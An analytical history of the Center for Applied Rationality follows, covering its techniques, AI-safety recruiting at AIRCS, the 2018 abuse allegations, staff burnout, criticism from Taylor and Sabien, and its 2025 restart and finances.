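Her main example was internal double crux, a technique she had developed. When a person's abstract reasoning and gut expectations disagree about a question, they talk back and forth with themselves until they reach a view they can fully accept. Salamon based the technique partly on how mathematically minded people read a textbook. They check that a proof is sound, notice that the theorem still does not feel obvious, and keep questioning themselves until it does.

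She took many people through a roughly 90-minute version about whether AI risk is real. AIRCS and MSFP featured it prominently, in large part because it often seemed to persuade people to take AI risk seriously. She later guessed that it had often let the more verbal part of the mind overpower the rest, even when the verbal part was mistaken.

A man Salamon calls "Bob" had burnt out badly while working on AI safety. After a session of internal double crux with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about this. He went back to the work and burnt out badly again about a year later.

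Bob's case shows that someone can leave a session wrongly convinced that an inner conflict is over, so what participants say straight afterwards is poor evidence that the technique works. It does not show that the session caused the second burnout, since Bob might have gone back anyway, and the work might have worn him out whatever he had felt beforehand. One case also cannot show how often this happens. Salamon had a number of similar stories about other people and other kinds of conflict, which makes her suspicion more plausible, but she did not say how many sessions had turned out well.

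A commenter who had learned the technique from CFAR remembered almost the opposite. They recalled being told to stay open to either outcome and to give the less verbal side room to express itself, and said they became better at listening to it. They also asked whether cases like Bob's were typical. Answering that would require following up with a large group of people who had done the exercise, and ideally comparing them with similar people who had not.

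### Making AIRCS look impressive

Salamon also described how recruiting had affected her own behaviour at AIRCS. Participants could not judge MIRI's private research directly, so she wanted the workshops to display MIRI's and CFAR's thinking skill as indirect evidence that MIRI might be good at research. She had told herself she was giving people true evidence, but she had worked backwards from wanting them to trust her and the organisations she worked with.

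She avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks. She offered opinions on alignment when she could back them up, but often kept quiet about views that might look foolish, or that went against MIRI's and seemed likely to be wrong. She also chose some classes and parts of the workshop's structure to make the staff look competent. She called this "minor deceptiveness" of a fairly normal kind, and suspected it had got in the way of real conversation.

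Participants at least knew they were at a recruiting event. In a comment under *CFAR update and new CFAR workshops*, someone who had worked on AIRCS wrote that AIRCS disclosed this on its website and that most or all participants had a technical interview before they came. Employers usually try to impress candidates, but even candidates who know they are being recruited can overrate their hosts if the hosts hide what they do not understand. AIRCS participants were deciding whether to devote their careers to research they could not see, so misleading them even slightly could do significant harm.

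Salamon's account of what she did is more credible than her account of its effects. She had little to gain by admitting that she had staged her own competence. Her claim that such habits kept CFAR from developing better techniques is much harder to check, because there was no similar organisation without those habits to compare CFAR with.

### How readers answered

One former CFAR employee thought readers might conclude that CFAR had simply been bad at its job. The project was extremely ambitious and, in this commenter's view, very likely to fail in some way whoever ran it. There may not have been many suitable people to find, and training might take ten years to show results. Salamon replied that she too had been trying to describe obstacles that any such group would face. The objection is fair, but a funder giving two-year grants has almost no way to tell slow success from failure if results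 take a decade.

CFAR does not seem to have decided in advance what failure would look like. A reader asked whether it had ever held a pre-mortem, in which a group imagines that its project has failed and works out why. Salamon wished it had, and said the staff had discussed running out of money and particular workshops not working, but as far as she remembered they had discussed little about how their long-term goals might fail.

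Another commenter thought CFAR was too weird to spread. The commenter said it had invented dozens of terms for things it could have said in ordinary language, and that bringing rationality to the masses required the most normal version possible. Salamon answered that reaching the masses had not been much of CFAR's mission, and that it taught fairly small groups who might do a lot of good. She later added that the founders had at first imagined clubs and schools reaching hundreds of thousands of people or more, but had mostly moved on from that idea by the first workshops in 2012.

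Salamon's answer deals with the objection about spreading, but in it she also admits that people had liked CFAR and given it money when it sounded as if it was going to do everything, and that she had failed to correct the impression. Donors who relied on CFAR's public appeals may therefore have misunderstood what they were paying for. Open Philanthropy is less likely to have done so, since its own grant pages emphasised careers.

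A commenter who knew the European workshops thought CFAR had got "quite far", and worried that people would remember the post as an account of how CFAR failed. The commenter credited CFAR with creating a balanced course, which is harder than it sounds because correcting only one error may leave someone worse off. For example, people who plan too optimistically may also undervalue distant rewards, and the two errors can partly cancel out. The commenter also blamed the Bay Area, which was full of people seeking influence and money for persuasion, so it needed rationality teaching but was perhaps a poor place to develop it.

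Salamon agreed that CFAR had done "some real, good things" and offered her own list:

- At the workshops people often "woke up" and became more able to reflect and choose, for at least four days or so and often, to a lesser extent, for several months.
- People met who were glad to have found each other.
- CFAR probably helped the EA movement keep caring about true beliefs as it grew, though she was not sure which way the effect had gone.
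- It helped people in EA feel free to have interests and feelings of their own.
- It encouraged more people to read Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, and to treat problems as things to solve.
- It taught several useful techniques, including double crux, in which two people look for the causes of their disagreement, and goal factoring, in which someone works out what an action is for and looks for better ways to get it.

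The list gives Salamon's best guesses, and she did not present it as complete. But it does not mention alignment researchers or careers in AI safety, the result Open Philanthropy had most wanted from the grants.

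## Criticism of CFAR's culture and the restart of its workshops, 2018–2026

In September 2018, eight months after Open Philanthropy renewed its support, three writers on Medium made serious allegations of abuse against a member of the Berkeley rationality community. He had taken part in two CFAR workshops, helped at three other programmes as a volunteer or contractor, and made friends among the staff. That month CFAR provisionally banned him from its events and apologised for its part in the affair.

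In 2017 CFAR had appointed a panel of three unpaid volunteers, one of them an employee, to hear disputes among alumni. A former partner of the man brought allegations to the panel in January 2018. In April the panel advised against a ban, and CFAR's leaders followed the advice. The panel's report left out the allegations to protect people's privacy, so the leaders did not learn from it that anyone had accused him of abuse. In a longer account the following year, CFAR wrote that its leaders should still have noticed something was wrong, because the report repeated the man's stories about himself almost word for word. After the Medium posts came out, the panel sent round an email that named the accuser, and CFAR disbanded the panel.

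CFAR thought it had been particularly unwise to let him help in 2017 at ESPR, the programme for teenagers, which Open Philanthropy was also funding. Many staff already found him manipulative at times, and they had kept him away from some other events, but case by case, without a formal policy. During the programme he invited a student under 18 to leave early and join him at a festival, after persuading a CFAR employee to ask the director for permission. Other staff stepped in, but the student had already decided not to go, and does not believe they were harmed. The employee left CFAR in November 2018.

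CFAR wrote that it had "messed up badly". It knew of no serious harm from the man's dealings with CFAR, but many people said they had met him at its events or trusted him more because they saw him there. It said the main failings were that staff had spent little time vetting guests and volunteers, and that CFAR had undervalued procedures that still work when someone manipulates the people running them. It promised to be more careful about invitations and made it easier for staff to veto a guest or raise a concern. By December 2019 CFAR had also reformed its hiring, admissions and conduct policies.

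The longer account is frank, and some people who saw a draft advised CFAR against publishing it because it might make CFAR look more responsible than it was. But CFAR published it about six months after the first apology, and a critic later pointed out that CFAR must have known some of the worst facts from the start, including the man's work at ESPR. CFAR also said little about what its new policies required, so outsiders could not tell whether the policies worked. Open Philanthropy published nothing that connects the end of its support with this episode.

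### Burnout

CFAR's December 2019 progress report said its staff "burn out regularly". Of the 13 long-term employees who had left by then, five said burnout was a substantial reason. Staff spent about a third of their working days at workshops, where they worked nearly all their waking hours, sometimes late into the night. CFAR was considering three-month sprints with a month between them for study and rest.

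A reader suggested that CFAR might simply need more operations staff. A former employee replied that a shortage of staff had little to do with the burnout. This employee had taken over from someone who burnt out, and had left "fairly burnt" three years later. Another reader thought burnout on this scale usually comes from an organisation's culture. CFAR believed its culture had improved over the previous two years and that staff trusted one another more.

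Five out of 13 is a small sample, and it leaves out those who stayed. People also have reasons to attribute a departure to burnout when the cause was a quarrel, or the reverse. Still, it is one of the few published figures on how hard the work was on CFAR's staff, and CFAR published it while asking for donations.

### Jessica Taylor's post and the replies

In October 2021 Jessica Taylor, one of the MIRI researchers in CFAR's case studies, published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. A former member of Leverage Research, another Bay Area group that combined psychological self-improvement with plans to save the world, had just described being harmed there. Taylor argued that most of what people found bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019. She wrote that she had a severe mental-health crisis in late 2017 and thought the social environment had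 contributed to it.

Her most detailed complaints concern MIRI, where she worked from 2015 to 2017. As MIRI's leaders came to expect advanced AI sooner, they made much of the research secret and told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People pressed her to accept that advanced AI was coming soon, and discouraged her from publishing her own forecast in case discussing it sped up AI development. She came to fear that ordinary acts such as writing a blog post could help destroy the world.

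Taylor had less to say about CFAR from her own experience. Her main complaint was about "debugging", conversations in which one person helps another find and remove a psychological obstacle. Salamon did a lot of it, and Taylor thought it reflected who had power, since senior people debugged junior ones and rarely the other way round. She had also heard that CFAR mixed debugging with discussions of staff conflicts, which could end in someone leaving, and she vaguely recalled that its employees were overworked. For the most part, she did not think CFAR's techniques were bad, and she did not regret choosing MIRI over Google.

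The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that Taylor had left out important context. He attributed her crisis, and most of the others she mentioned, to a separate circle that was hostile to both organisations and recruited from the people around them. He admitted that he lacked hard evidence for some of this. Taylor answered him that December in *Occupational Infohazards*, noting that her first post's score had fallen from over 200 to 61 while his comment had reached 382. Readers evidently found him persuasive, though few of them can have known the people involved. Even if he was right about the crises, he had not answered what she said about debugging.

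People who had worked at CFAR responded to the criticism after a pseudonymous commenter with experience of the organisation gave a harsher account than Taylor's. Salamon wrote that at least three people at CFAR had a lot of debugging "sort of forced on them", in ways that were "clearly not okay in hindsight". She thought most staff had not experienced this and that it had been worse in the early years. She regretted it and said she would no longer let people extensively debug those they had direct power over.

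Duncan Sabien, the former curriculum director, remembered fewer than five debugging sessions with junior colleagues in three years, and said he hadn't pushed for any of them. But he confirmed that CFAR had required staff to join in Circling, a group exercise in which people talk openly about what they notice and feel in the moment. He had stayed away for several months, until CFAR told him it was part of his job. He rejected other parts of the pseudonymous account outright. Having worked at both CFAR and MIRI, he also disliked the habit of treating them as one institution.

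Salamon had first said that Taylor's post spoke for her. A colleague objected that this endorsed a misleading comparison with Leverage, since CFAR had never required its staff to sign agreements against criticising it and had encouraged them to share their ideas in public. Salamon conceded most of this, but thought the colleague was understating how many people had been affected by debugging and how bad it had sometimes been.

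The commenters also argued about who was in a position to judge. One person who claimed "significant involvement" with CFAR in 2014 and 2015 said the pseudonymous account fitted what they had seen and heard. A full-time employee from those years asked what that involvement had been, since the two had not worked together. The person described guest teaching at one workshop, some talks about the curriculum, and a number of retreats and parties. That is enough to notice how people treated one another, but not to know how common forced debugging was. Full-time staff had seen more, but those with secure positions may not have seen what happened to their juniors, as Sabien acknowledged in his own case. Salamon said she might be wrong about how common and how bad the problem had been, because people with power easily underestimate what it is like to lack it. She offered to give the addresses of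 past and present staff to anyone trustworthy who would survey them anonymously. Such a survey would be a much better way to settle the question than comparing memories in a comment thread.

### Sabien's warning

CFAR announced its return in September 2025, in *CFAR update and new CFAR workshops*. In the comments, Sabien wrote that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending the workshops. He had not dealt with CFAR since 2019, but had worked with much of its current staff for three years.

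He said he had directly observed that some of them had agendas of their own, often undisclosed and not always about AI, and that a participant's interests might rank second, third or lower. He saw no problem for "95+% of participants", but he thought the rest were people a staff member had some use for and might try to manoeuvre. He thought workshops made people vulnerable because they spend days in isolation rethinking their goals and habits under instructors of higher status. He expected no improvement now that he and several other former colleagues were gone, and he gave little weight to assurances of reform from people who had repeatedly failed in new ways.

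Salamon denied it, saying she had felt a duty of care throughout and had generally told participants when she had an agenda relevant to them, such as recruiting for AI safety. She distinguished the accusation from the mistakes she had been admitting since 2020, which concerned the group's culture. She meant what she calls "narrative syncing", in which people seem to be exchanging information but are really settling what everyone in the group is supposed to think. She thought CFAR had treated individuals decently but had taught them, as a group, to defer too much.

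Another commenter, Tsvi, made a criticism closer to that one. He thought CFAR had often helped people, himself included, but had also fairly often damaged their thinking, because it did not treat newcomers as having an equal right to shape the group's view of things. He doubted that piecemeal fixes would work. Salamon agreed that the problem was hard to patch, and said this was more or less why the restart had taken five years.

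A former colleague from AIRCS supported her on the treatment of individuals. About a quarter of an AIRCS workshop was Circling, so staff might spend days in deeply personal conversation with a participant and then quickly decide in a meeting that the person was not good enough to hire. The colleague found this uncomfortable but knew of no case of staff exploiting or mistreating a participant, and asked to hear of any.

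Sabien described no such case. One reader complained that a charge without details is impossible to answer and would leave CFAR under suspicion indefinitely, and that readers might not even consider the conduct wrong if they knew what it was. Sabien replied that he was being as specific as he could under constraints he wished he did not have. He also thought the almost even split in votes on his warning was what one would expect if CFAR had harmed a small minority, though a similar split would be expected if CFAR had harmed nobody and readers disagreed about whom to trust.

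His testimony deserves some weight, because he ran the mainline workshops for about two years and gained nothing obvious by speaking. But his 95% figure is an impression. Taken literally, it would allow for up to about 95 cases among the roughly 1,900 attendances CFAR has counted, and nobody has documented nearly that many. Salamon's denial is also weaker than it looks, because she admitted in 2022 that she had chosen some AIRCS classes to impress participants. She and Sabien may partly disagree about whether that counts as an undisclosed agenda.

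### Mania and psychosis

The announcement advised people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, or at least to consult their psychiatrist first. One commenter was alarmed that a course in telling what is real needed such a warning. Salamon replied that of about 1,800 people who had attended events of four and a half days or longer, she knew of two who had a full manic or psychotic episode during a workshop or shortly after it. She also knew of one person who had such an episode after signing up but before attending.

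The second group is a sensible comparison, but Salamon did not say how large it was or how long its members had waited. There were too few cases, and she counted only those she happened to hear about, so the figures cannot establish whether workshops raise the risk. They suggest that episodes this severe were rare. She also suspected that a number of people had suffered subtler damage to their skills and outlook that neither they nor CFAR could easily detect, and she expected some of that to continue.

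### Salamon's reassessment

Salamon wrote in *What's going on at CFAR?* (December 2025) that a large majority of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 had come from people worried about AI risk. They gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. CFAR's 2018 accounts are consistent with this, as half of its income of about $2.2 million came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Many participants also paid the workshop fee more readily because they regarded it as an expense of doing good.

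Salamon now thinks her own fear made the workshops worse. She was scared about AI "all the time", and she found participants most worth her attention if they might work on AI safety in a MIRI-like way, give money or spread CFAR's culture. She was too tired to take much interest in people who could do things CFAR's staff could not. The alumni community narrowed as others adopted the same standards. This adds to her 2022 argument that CFAR learned from the wrong feedback, because here the goal itself determined whom she listened to.

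This was also hard on the staff. Many worked more than 60 hours a week, and Salamon compared the strain on them and their working relationships to that of life in a touring band. She also regretted that staff had sometimes used CFAR's techniques to get a colleague to push harder for a project they themselves cared about.

She also admitted that she had sometimes withheld information about how CFAR worked so that people could not criticise its plans. Between 2014 and 2020 she panicked whenever a serious public discussion cast doubt on CFAR, because she expected many of the staff to become discouraged. She did not say that she had misled any funder. But Open Philanthropy relied on CFAR to gather much of the evidence about CFAR's results, and it was hard to share bad news at CFAR.

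Under Salamon's changes, all instructors and curriculum developers work very part-time and are paid by the hour, partly for their health and partly so that their livelihoods do not depend on CFAR's survival. CFAR no longer recruits for AI safety or tells people that a workshop will help with AI risk. Participants are supposed to try a technique because it makes sense to them, and to keep using it only if they can see that it helps them. If CFAR cannot cover its costs this way, Salamon plans to close it rather than return to the old model.

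These changes remove much of the old incentive to treat participants as recruits. They do less to address Sabien's distrust of particular people, and Salamon is still executive director. She also wrote that safety and vetting matter to CFAR but are not its highest priority, and that it was considering rehiring a co-founder. In its account of the 2018 allegations, CFAR had said that this person would not hold any staff or volunteer role again. Salamon disclosed the possible rehire in a fundraising post so that donors who objected could decline to give, and said she had worked well with the co-founder elsewhere for two years. This was more open than CFAR's handling of invitations in 2017, but it meant CFAR was reconsidering one of the few specific commitments it made after the allegations.

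### The new workshops

CFAR held its first pilot workshop in California from 5 to 9 November 2025, after a very small trial at a summer camp. The workshop kept the old format, with about 25 participants, and roughly two-thirds of its content came from earlier workshops. Much of the new material was meant to help people use the techniques without overriding the parts of themselves they do not understand. Fees ran from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income, and participants could ask for a refund if they felt two weeks later that the workshop had not been worth the money.

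CFAR lost about $28,400 on the workshop. It hoped to run four workshops in 2026, starting with one near Austin, Texas, from 21 to 25 January. It expected to lose about $130,600 on the four if they went like the first. A workshop with 25 people paying full price would make a profit, so the losses come from empty places and financial aid.

| Item in CFAR's plan for 2026 | Expected net cost |
|---|---|
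| Four workshops | about $130,600 |
| Administration | about $72,000 |
| Venue, after rentals and savings on CFAR's own events | $20,000–$50,000 |
| Curriculum development | about $25,000 |

CFAR had $129,000 available in December 2025, enough for about four months, and wanted another $200,000 in donations to get comfortably through 2026. It was a much smaller operation than the one Open Philanthropy had funded. If it couldn't raise enough donations, CFAR could sell its venue and use the money to operate for a few years. It later scheduled a workshop for 30 September to 4 October 2026, which suggests that Salamon chose to continue after the pilots.

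CFAR thought the November workshop had gone "quite well". Participants gave their highest ratings to Questing, a three-and-a-half-hour exercise in which two partners take turns working on a problem they choose while the other helps as directed. Similar exercises had left many earlier participants feeling hurried or attacked. More people than usual remarked on how friendly everyone was. The instructor Jack Carroll told Salamon that, for the first time, he had liked the participants instead of feeling at war with them. He later said that "at war" was an exaggeration, and that he had always liked them in many ways but had felt obliged to represent CFAR and its skills. Salamon took all this as a sign that the workshops no longer did things "to" people. Her concern that they did had been her main reason for hesitating to restart them.

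Salamon's account is reasonable evidence that the workshop felt different. Participants could tell by the last day whether they had felt rushed or pushed, and the instructors could compare it with dozens of earlier workshops. But the participants had chosen to attend a revived CFAR, the staff badly wanted the change to have worked, and Salamon reported impressions and selected remarks without the scores.

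The surveys can show much less about the harm Sabien described. If the old workshops harmed 5% of participants, the most his figure allows, about 28% of workshops with 25 people would have harmed nobody by chance. CFAR would need about 60 consecutive participants without a case before it could say with 95% confidence that the rate was now below 5%, and it would have to recognise every case. An exit survey is badly suited to recognising cases. Salamon's "Bob" left his session happy and burnt out again about a year later, and people cannot report an agenda that an instructor has hidden from them. CFAR would learn more if someone outside the organisation interviewed every participant a year later.
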